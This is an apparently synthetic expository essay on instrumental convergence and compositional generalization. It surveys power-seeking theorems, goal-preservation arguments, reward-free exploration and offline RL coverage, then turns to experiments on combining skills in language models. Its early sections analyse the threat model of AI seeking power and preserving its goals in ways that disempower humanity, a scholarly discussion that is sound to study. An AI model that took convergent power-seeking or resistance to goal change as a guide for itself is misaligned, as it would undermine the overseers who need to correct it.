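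The roulette result depends on letting the agent have a separate, unrelated desire about every possible history, including how many rounds it plays. A glass-sphere agent has no such desires. It values two histories equally if they produce the same number of spheres, and it will normally produce more if it declines to play. Gallow could fairly reply that ruling out the other desires assumes a lot about the agent. This would be a good reply for his purpose, which is to assess arguments that start from near-total ignorance of an AI's desires. But the claim about competence starts from a particular goal, so we can use what we know about that goal.

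Even when we know an agent's goal, convergence may be of little use for predicting its everyday decisions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options, so knowing that power is a convergent goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do. This is probably true of a choice between two similar workshops. According to the paper, convergence results should predict more when agents have a chance to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

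### Which goals to count

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) distinguishes three versions of the convergence thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the usual case for danger from power-seeking AI needs the third version and that the theorems don't establish it. For example, money would further many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

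The claim about unprecedented goals depends on something like the first version, not the third, and on the assumption that the agent pursues the subgoals its own plan requires. But two of Thorstad's objections to the theorems, both about how they count goals, also matter here.

One is a case he calls Dreamland. He starts with an environment in which the agent can enter a single shutdown state or one of two rooms, then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. It might count sheep there in many slightly different ways. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see that the new states are much alike and value them alike, one concedes that the number of states was never good evidence about what the agent would do.

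The four-state example has the same weakness. If we split A into four slightly different versions and give each an independent reward, there are seven end states, and the hub is best for only 3/7 of goals. If all four versions must have the same reward, the fraction returns to 3/4. The result depends on which differences between outcomes can affect the reward; the colour of the workshop door, for example, shouldn't affect the glass-sphere agent's reward.

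Thorstad's other objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not rearranged versions of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One rearrangement swaps these numbers, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out to be a robber. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this point, noting that although their vote gives every member of an orbit equal weight, some members may be more likely in practice because designers try to specify good rewards.

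Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* instead considers which strategies are best for most goals that have a compact description. "As many glass spheres of prime weight as possible" is such a goal, whereas a random assignment of rewards to a million states usually isn't. Compact goals seem closer to those that someone might give an AI in a sentence. However, the orbit theorem doesn't prove anything about a majority of compact goals. We still have to work out a plan for a particular strange goal to find out whether it has ordinary subgoals.

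### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

The results disagree on whether the final goal stays in control, as the direction premise requires. In Gallow's simplest case of desire preservation, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes by its present standards, instead of the third outcome it would get by changing them. When the values of the three outcomes are independent and identically distributed, keeping the desires is best with probability 2/3, which is the hub formula with N = 2.

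Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. Their objection applies only to goal preservation, so an agent that still wants spheres has the same reason to get money and glass.

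A reader's objection, which appears with the LessWrong post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, suggests that AIs may judge all future states by their present values. Such an agent maximises E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)], where V₀ is its present scale of values. On that scale, a future in which it has stopped making spheres is bad even if it will then be content. This reply seems convincing for agents of that kind, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent works this way. The direction premise therefore needs evidence about actual systems.

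### Agents that do not know the best moves

An optimal policy already includes the right action in every state. Turner and colleagues stress that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases but don't prove it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly say that assuming exact maximisation is close to assuming omniscience. Their model suggests what a less capable agent would do if it could figure out how, but not whether it could figure that out.

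An appendix by Turner and colleagues shows that the option that gives an optimal agent more power can give a learning agent less. They note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. In their example, an agent has 10^(10^10) possible actions and can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power on the right, where it can choose among three end states. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth. For practical purposes it can reach only one end state on the right, so it has more power on the left.

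If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent that knows everything can expect 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. The agent that doesn't know the two special actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, and the same 2/3 on the left. A written description of those actions would give it a reason to go right instead of left. Human text could help a language model in the same way. Money is a hub only for an agent that knows how to earn it and what it can buy, and people have explained both. For an undocumented-means goal, the special action may be one that nobody has found.

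Imperfect skill also changes the four-state example. Suppose the agent reaches the hub with probability p and otherwise ends up with nothing, while it can always reach A. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, trying for the hub is best for 3p/4 of goals, which is only 45% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If the hub leads to 99 end states, the same agent should try for it for about 59% of goals. A subgoal that opens up enough options can therefore be worth pursuing for most goals even if the agent often fails to reach it.

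The theorems also don't show how the agent should reach the hub. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that it will win but not its next move. An optimal agent might make money by a method no human has thought of, in which case human text would describe the subgoal but not the best way to achieve it. The claim about language models can still hold, because it compares performance on an unprecedented goal with performance on an ordinary one, not with the optimum. Selling marbles may be a poor way to raise money compared with the best possible method, but it is equally poor when the goal is as ordinary as buying a boat.

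## Proofs about learning that serves any goal

The theorems about optimal policies assume the agent already knows where each action leads. A real agent has to learn this, and an agent with an unprecedented goal will usually have learned most of it before anyone gave it the goal. Whether that knowledge is enough to pursue the goal depends largely on how the agent learned it.

### Exploring before anyone names the goal

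*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unfamiliar environment and records what happens, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to work out a good policy from its records, without acting again. The reward function can be very strange, and can even be designed by an adversary to be difficult.

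Because any state could turn out to matter, the agent tries to visit them all:

1. For each state and each time step, it pretends that being in that state at that time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. It then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records the results.
3. It uses the records to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state.
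4. When the reward function arrives, it computes a nearly optimal policy for the environment it has estimated.

Suppose there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − p, the agent can find a policy within ε of the best possible total for any reward function, after at most

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

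episodes of exploration. Here c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). When ε is very small, the first term is the larger one, so halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many episodes. The guarantee is the same for a reward function that nobody has ever wanted to maximise as for an ordinary one.

Preparing for every goal takes more episodes than preparing for one. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that any method that prepares for all reward functions needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. An agent with one known goal only has to learn how good each action's results are for that goal, but an agent preparing for all goals has to learn how likely each possible next state is, because some reward function may depend on that probability.

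Most of those reward functions, however, are not goals that anyone could state. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N reward functions whose sample requirement has only one factor of S and grows with log N. A hundred bits can specify 2¹⁰⁰ goals, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 69. Preparing for every goal with a short description may therefore take far fewer samples than preparing for every possible goal. The extra factor also depends on the type of environment. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), it does not arise in linear Markov decision processes, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of known features.

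The theorem guarantees little about goals that even the best policy is very unlikely to achieve. Jin and colleagues let the agent neglect states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since these add almost nothing to the expected total reward. But if a goal rewards only such a state, every policy is close to optimal, including one that does nothing. The guarantee is therefore true but useless for an agent seeking a discovery that even the best researcher would make once in a million attempts.

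A reward function also can't assign different rewards to outcomes that the states represent identically. If the agent's records describe each glass sphere only as small, medium or large, no amount of data in that form will help it produce prime weights.

### Reusing policies learned for other goals

An agent may instead have practised some goals and then receive another. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as

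r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ are a list of numbers describing what happened, such as how many marbles the agent finished and how many grams of glass it used. The weights w give the value of each feature for a particular goal. An old policy π then has the value

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ^π are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows π, with later amounts discounted. A new goal changes only w, so the agent can work out how well an old policy would serve that goal without trying the policy again.

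For example, ignoring discounting, suppose a policy produces 100 marbles from 540 grams of glass. If a marble is worth 1 and a gram of glass costs 0.1, the policy is worth 100 − 54 = 46. If the price of glass doubles, the policy is worth 100 − 108 = −8, and the agent should look for another one.

The method for combining old policies is called generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent considers every pairing of an action with an old policy and estimates the value of taking that action and then following that policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy. It can be better than all of them, for example by using one policy to buy glass and another to sell marbles.

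They also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best policy for a new goal i, given that it has learned optimal policies for other goals j:

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The loss must be small if those estimates are accurate and the agent has practised a goal with similar weights.

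In one experiment, a simulated agent collected three kinds of object whose values changed 250 times. It earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on four of twelve target positions and also improved at reaching the other eight. However, the arm's features were its distances to all twelve targets, so it already had the features that defined the eight new goals.

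Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the bound to any reward function r, including those outside the span of the features, i.e. those that no choice of weights can express. If r_i is a close approximation that the features can express, then

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (max|r − r_i| + min_j max|r_i − r_j| + ε)

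The guarantee suggests that performance should decline gradually as the goal moves away from the features, but it soon becomes uninformative. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can lose more than that. Once the distance between r and r_i reaches 1/2, the first term of the bound alone is that large, so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss.

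The glass-sphere goal reaches this point if the only features are the number of spheres and their total weight. The goal gives 1 for each sphere of prime weight and 0 for any other. In a weighted sum of the two features, a sphere's value is a linear function of its weight, but the correct values at 3, 4 and 5 grams are 1, 0 and 1. Any linear function is off by at least 1/2 at one or more of these weights. So the agent gets no useful guarantee, even though its goal is about familiar objects.

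Adding "finished a sphere of prime weight" to the features puts the goal back in their span. An agent that knows arithmetic can calculate this feature for any sphere it has weighed. It must then find out how many such spheres its old policies produce, which it can do from old records if they include exact weights. If a goal is inexpressible, the agent may not know what feature to add.

An agent may also be able to do more than combine its old policies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes planning and further training after the new reward is given, because both can produce behaviour that the learned representation did not already contain. A language-model agent can plan before it acts, so its old policies don't strictly limit what it can do.

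### One poorly covered step

A model trained on text learns from records that people made for their own purposes. The closest mathematical setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data and can't try out actions itself. What it can learn depends on coverage, i.e. how fully the data include the situations a good plan passes through.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a concentrability ratio:

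C = max over s and a of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of the plan π's steps that take action a in state s (with later steps counting for less), and μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. Because C is a maximum, the worst-covered step determines it.

Suppose a plan has ten equally weighted steps, and the data cover nine of them well. The tenth might be cooling two-gram spheres without cracking them.

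| Step | Frequency in the plan | Frequency in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of steps 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Step 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Step 10, if nobody recorded it | 0.1 | 0 | Infinite |

The plan's ratio, C, is 1,000, even though nine of its ten steps have a ratio of 2. With N records and S states, the algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues study falls short of the best policy by at most about √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For the same guarantee, the agent therefore needs 500 times as much data as it would if all ten steps had a ratio of 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, for a single choice among several actions, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √(C/N) when C is at least 2.

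If step 10 never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears, no matter how many records there are of the other nine steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that no algorithm can then guarantee doing better than the policy that produced the data. That is the worst case, and Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their algorithm can also compete with other policies that the data cover, even if those policies aren't optimal. An agent that can't learn to make two-gram spheres might still do nearly as well as the best plan for buying assorted spheres and sorting them.

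This is a problem for the shared-means premise as a basis for competence. A plan made mostly of familiar subgoals can still have no guarantee if one essential step is missing from the data.

Rare steps also affect which plan a cautious agent chooses. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger for actions with fewer records. Without it, an agent could pick a bad action that happened to go well the one time someone tried it. In a million records, step 10 would appear about 100 times and each other step about 50,000 times, so the penalty for step 10 would be about 22 times as large. A cautious agent might therefore buy and sort spheres even when making them would produce more.

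Copying the most common action is worse still. In the single-choice case, it works very well if the right action makes up more than half of the data, but it fails completely if C is above 2. Most glassmakers have no reason to aim for two grams, so an agent that copied the most popular size would get the weight wrong no matter how many records it had.

However, the data need not contain the whole plan in order. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) compares methods that evaluate whole sequences of actions with methods that use the state reached after each action. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of ten steps, and the people who made the data chose at random. Only one sequence in 1,024 then matches a particular plan, but half of the records at each step show the plan's action. A method that uses states can learn from all of those records.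 This gives some theoretical support to the composition premise, provided the state includes everything that matters for later steps, such as whether the workshop has gas. Finding out how well trained models combine known steps requires experiments.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It defines coverage by the probability that a model assigns to high-quality responses after its initial training on text. Coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of later training and of Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the best. If one response in 10,000 contains a workable plan, 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and Best-of-N still needs a way to recognise it.

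Asking a model for a better result than usual has similar limits. Some agents learn to predict which actions accompanied a given total reward, and users then request a high total. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that this works, assuming coverage and a nearly deterministic environment.

### What success at many goals requires

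Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from the agent's competence instead of its data. They prove that an agent that is good enough at sufficiently varied goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
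- The agent observes the whole state and follows a deterministic policy, which chooses an action on the basis of the history and the goal.
- For all goals made up of at most n successive subgoals, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here n must be greater than 1.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who can see only how the agent behaves when given different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

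√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most about 0.11. Raising n to 201 lowers that bound to about 0.05.

The proof has the agent choose between incompatible goals. For example, the agent might choose between "at most 20 of the next 50 spheres crack" and "more than 20 crack", with no way to influence the result afterward. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely outcome. By changing the number 20 and seeing where the agent's choice switches, one can estimate how often spheres crack. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n such combined goals, not at every goal in the class.

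Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered accurate models when the agents did well on average at long goals.

This supports the idea that broad competence carries over to new goals, since an accurate model of the environment can in principle guide a plan for any well-defined objective. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It also assumes competence at varied goals, so it can't explain how a language model would become competent. An agent that is good only at goals it can achieve in one step need not have learned a model.

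Even a competent agent may know little about rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.007, almost seven times P. Richens and colleagues therefore say that an imperfect agent need not learn some unlikely transitions. An agent could run an ordinary glass workshop successfully without learning about a rare reaction that hardly ever affects its products. If a strange goal depended on that reaction, the agent's success at ordinary goals would be a poor guide to whether it could achieve the strange one.

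Two of the assumptions are quite unrealistic for a small business. The agent can't see everything relevant, such as what its customers will want next month, and it may not be able to recover from bankruptcy. Later work relaxes the requirement to observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly at random, although the model that can be extracted from a randomised agent is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average at betting goals. Such an agent's memory must distinguish histories that imply different predictions, or the agent will lose bets it could have won.

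### Gaps in human writing

Of these theorems, only those in *The Coverage Principle* are about language models. Applying the others to models trained on text is an inference that the papers do not prove.

Jin and colleagues describe an agent that tries to reach every state because any state might matter later. People mostly explore what serves their own goals, and they write about only part of what they find. Human writing therefore probably has gaps where nobody had a reason to explore, and the goal-specific steps of an unprecedented plan are most likely to fall in those gaps. Ordinary goals also involve poorly documented steps, but someone who shared the goal has often had a reason to write about them.

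For an odd-criterion goal, the gaps may be small. Few people have written about making two-gram glass spheres, but many have written about making slightly larger marbles. The theorems for small, finite environments treat these as separate states, so data on one provide no information about the other. A language model can use the similarity between them. It can also learn from general statements. For example, one formula relating weight, density and diameter covers every size of sphere, whereas individual records might need an entry for each. Counting how often a step appears in text would therefore often make the text's coverage of that step look worse than it is.

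For an undocumented-means goal, the central step never appears in the text. Texts on plant physiology might help an agent guess how to make an oak drop its last leaf at a chosen second, but the coverage results don't guarantee that the guess will work. The text could also mislead the agent about steps that do appear in it, since people may report successes more often than failures.

An agent that can act can also gather new data. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will need to do some learning during the task wherever it can't feasibly learn an accurate model beforehand, and that the speed of its interaction with the environment will limit this learning. The glass-sphere agent could make a test batch, weigh the spheres and adjust its method within a few days, while the oak agent might get one useful trial each autumn.

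To decide when to run a test, the agent has to notice when its knowledge is poor. The cautious algorithm can do this by counting its records of each action. A language model has no such count, and it might describe how to cool a two-gram sphere as confidently as how to cool a marble.

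## Experiments on combining known skills

The composition premise requires compositional generalization, or success on new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers were testing neural networks for it years before language models could use a web browser.

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests whether a network can carry out new combinations of familiar commands. Someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". The networks of the time often failed at this, and people took the result to show that they learned particular combinations instead of a rule for combining. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues drew the steps of fixed procedures, such as multiplying whole numbers, as graphs. They found that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do worse as the graph gets more complex,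 which suggested a limit in the design. In the Skill-Mix test, by Dingli Yu and colleagues (2024), a model must write a text that shows several named skills at once. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, cite Skill-Mix as evidence that models do much worse when they have to coordinate several skills. They attribute this to training text that contains plenty of examples of each skill but few of most complex combinations.

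Some later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Redhardt and colleagues in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations, provided the data had enough coverage. It also cites work by Chang and colleagues in which coverage was not always enough. Most of this research used supervised training or examples in the prompt. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, but its effect on composition is less well understood.

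### Practising single steps or whole tasks

He and colleagues tested whether a model that practises steps separately can then do tasks that need many of them. They describe a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second needs the result of the first. In the glass-sphere plan, for example, an arrow would run from "weigh the sphere" to "decide whether the weight is prime". They distinguish three levels of composition:

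- A single-skill chain repeats one skill, so the difficulty is to stay correct for many steps.
- A multi-skill chain uses different skills in sequence, so the model also has to turn the result of one into the input of another.
- A branch-merge graph contains separate lines of work that later join, so the model also has to find and combine results from much earlier.

The tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. A single-step task might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask for the list after inserting 4 at position 2, counting from zero. The answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, and ask only for the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. He and colleagues used five kinds of data structure for the chains. For the branch-merge graphs, the model had to split a list of numbers into smaller and smaller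 pieces, calculate totals for each piece, and combine these from the bottom up.

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). One copy practised only single steps and another practised only whole tasks. Both trained for the same number of rounds and got a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For a whole task, the length is both the initial size of the data structure and the number of operations.

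| Type of task | Whole-task performance after practising single steps | Whole-task performance after practising whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Slightly better than the original model | Clearly better |
| Multi-skill chain | Little or no better | Clearly better |
| Branch-merge graph | Little better, and soon close to zero as length grows | Much better, but also falls sharply with length |

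Practising whole tasks also maintained or improved performance on single steps. Practising single steps often improved performance on those steps but didn't reliably improve performance on whole tasks. The multi-skill result also held for two other models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

A whole task with ten operations gives the model more practice than a task with one, which may explain part of the difference on the chains. But on the branch-merge problems, every version of the model was already close to perfect at the single steps, so more practice at those steps could hardly have helped. The models lacked the ability to keep track of the parts and put them together.

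How the model practised whole tasks also mattered. He et al. compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, while the model trained by reinforcement learning held up better.

In two further tests, He and colleagues changed the shape of the trees or the number of connections in the graphs instead of the length, and the model that had practised whole tasks still did better than the original. But it improved only modestly on tasks that needed a skill it had not practised. In one, a model that had practised building trees from single numbers had to build them from points on a plane, which requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Others presented a tree problem as a list of patients booking appointments, or a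 graph problem as spaceships travelling between planets, so the model had to work out the formal problem for itself. Training directly on the tasks with points on a plane helped much more, so the small model could learn the missing operation but didn't get it from practice at combining others. An undocumented-means goal poses the same difficulty on a larger scale.

In the last experiment, one copy of the four-billion-parameter model trained on 300 requests that each needed one call to a software tool, and another trained on 300 requests that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. As before, training on single calls didn't carry over well to multiple calls, while training on multiple calls worked for both. He and colleagues call this a pilot study. It is an easier test than running a business because the model writes all the calls in one answer, so it never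 has to use the result of one call to decide on the next.

### When good steps make a bad plan

He and colleagues also prove a limit on how well single-step practice can predict success at a whole task. If ε is the model's average error rate on the practice problems, then

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

C is the largest ratio between how often a situation arises over a whole task and how often it arises in practice. For a task of T steps that the model has some chance of completing, C is at least T. So a model with an error rate of 0.5% could fail a 40-step task up to 20% of the time, even if its practice matched the task perfectly.

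C can be much larger than T if the task leads to situations that are rare in the practice problems. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with poorly covered steps. Suppose one situation makes up one practice problem in a thousand and the model always gets it wrong. Its average error rate could still be only 0.1%, but it will fail every whole task that passes through that situation. Branch-merge graphs are worse because several steps can be ready at once, and single-step problems never require the model to choose between them. Even a perfect score on single-step problems therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will choose well.

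Inferring skill at single steps from success on whole tasks is safer than inferring the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the task, then a model that completes 95% of whole tasks must get the first step right at least 95% of the time. This helps explain why practising whole tasks also improved single steps.

A plan for an unprecedented goal is likely to produce rare situations, even when each skill it uses is common. An agent may have read a lot about both sorting software and glassmaking, but little about software that has to reject a batch because the furnace was two degrees too hot.

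### Learning how to combine

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report results that seem much more favourable. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model to predict the output of each. Reinforcement learning then enabled the model to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, for pairs it had not seen combined. The model could also do this for chains of more than two functions, which it had not practised.

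After practising combining skills on one task, the model could also combine skills on another, as long as it had already learned the second task's individual skills. Training the model to predict the text of the same data produced none of these effects.

This does not contradict the results of He and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained by reinforcement learning on individual functions alone became very good at them but failed to combine them. It learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it, and simple combinations were enough. Both groups therefore found that a model has to practise combining skills as well as practising the individual skills.

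Studies disagree about how this practice can start. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of problems in a finite field, a finite number system with its own addition and multiplication. The model could already solve the problems individually. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved it substantially if it had seen worked examples of two-problem chains, and had no effect otherwise. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

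*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar effect with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up with worked combinations brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the training budget.

A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what sometimes works. The training run that He and colleagues used had 30 rounds, each with 128 problems and five attempts per problem, or 19,200 attempts in total. If it never improved, a model that solved one combined problem in ten would succeed about 1,900 times in such a run, while a model that solved one in 10,000 would succeed about twice and have very little to learn from. This would explain both results if the model that Yuan and colleagues trained already solved some combinations by luck and the one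 in *Select and Improve* almost never did. But the experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess.

Individual skills are still necessary. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model in two ways. The model reached 10.46% accuracy on the paper's zero-shot test after supervised training on combined problems, and 36.93% when it was first taught the individual skills and then trained on combined problems with reinforcement learning.

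A model can also learn individual skills from problems that combine them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), the training data contained only chains of three functions. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training improved performance on single functions by 43.7% and on unseen combinations of two to eight functions by an average of 40.3%. It helped much less on combinations the model had already seen. This setup resembles training on human writing, which mostly describes people doing several things for some purpose rather than isolated skills.

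Wei and colleagues found that adding a small number of training examples that combine skills can substantially improve a model's performance. They trained a model on 4,000 instructions that each needed one skill, then added 500 that each needed two. Its score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions that another language model grades, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. The added examples may also have been better in other ways, so combining skills may not account for the whole gain.

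The transfer result of Yuan and colleagues is the most useful of these for the claim about unprecedented goals. Nobody could train a model on the combinations of skills needed for every strange goal, but if the ability to combine skills carries over from one task to another, a model can practise on ordinary projects and then apply the ability to making glass spheres. However, the experiment showed transfer between two artificial tasks with clearly defined skills, and glassmaking and bookkeeping are much less alike than two sets of functions.

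### Skills that have to merge

In the chains above, the model can finish one step before it begins another, but some problems require it to use two skills together in a way that neither one suggests. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models with seven billion parameters on pairs of mathematical skills and then tested them on such problems. For example, a model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

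Each pair of skills had about a thousand training problems, none of which required both skills. Training often worked well on the separate skills. For example, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems usually improved little or not at all, and it did not improve for divisors and polynomials. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a similar one reduced the gain considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

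Some of these failures come from weakness in a single skill rather than from combining skills. Accuracy on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model that usually fails at one part of a problem will usually fail at the whole. The training also included no combined problems, so Yuan and colleagues would predict this poor result.

Sun and colleagues also tested problems that look familiar but need a different method from the one in training, and accuracy often stayed at zero. On matrix rank problems, the original model solved 70% of the unusual cases, and training on the usual ones lowered this by 30 points. Practice with a standard method can therefore make a model less likely to find a different one when a problem requires it. The same could happen to the glass-sphere agent if long experience of making marbles made it slower to see that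 smaller spheres are better.

### Learning the parts from a prompt

Many agents learn about a task from material they are given, such as a manual or a web page, without further training. An agent with an unprecedented goal will often have separate instructions for each step but no example of the whole plan. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this problem with 12 openly available models and nine tasks that combined skills.

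In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". Given "Rich Humble" with both signs, the model should answer "Proud Poor". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few examples of both together. The signs have no such meaning in ordinary text, so the model has to learn their meanings from the examples, much as it does in planning tests with renamed symbols.

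More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. For one model with 13 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the examples of each operation increased from 2 to 30. The models often treated the combined question as one of the simple ones, and only swapped the words or only gave their opposites. Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably fix this. A model might correctly find the opposites in its first step, then do both operations again instead of only swapping the words.

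Liu and colleagues then labelled each example with its place in the sequence. An example of the swap alone, for instance, became an example of the whole task with the first step missing. The table gives some models' average accuracy, in per cent, with 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination.

| Model | Plain examples | Intermediate results shown | Every step labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
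| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 8 billion | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

Eleven of the 12 models did better with labelled steps than with plain examples. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising which instruction belonged to which part of the task. Llama 3.3, one of the more recent models, did about as well when simply shown the intermediate results. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5, so the results may be a poor guide to current agents.

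### Software that breaks up the task

The labels help because someone else has already organised part of the task. A harness, the software around a language model, does this more generally. It controls what text the model sees at each call, which tools the model can use and what happens to its answers. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of calls that each look familiar to the model.

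They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, both alone and in several harnesses. The most successful was the Recursive Language Model, which works roughly like this:

1. The harness stores a long document outside the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces.
3. The program sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model with a short question.
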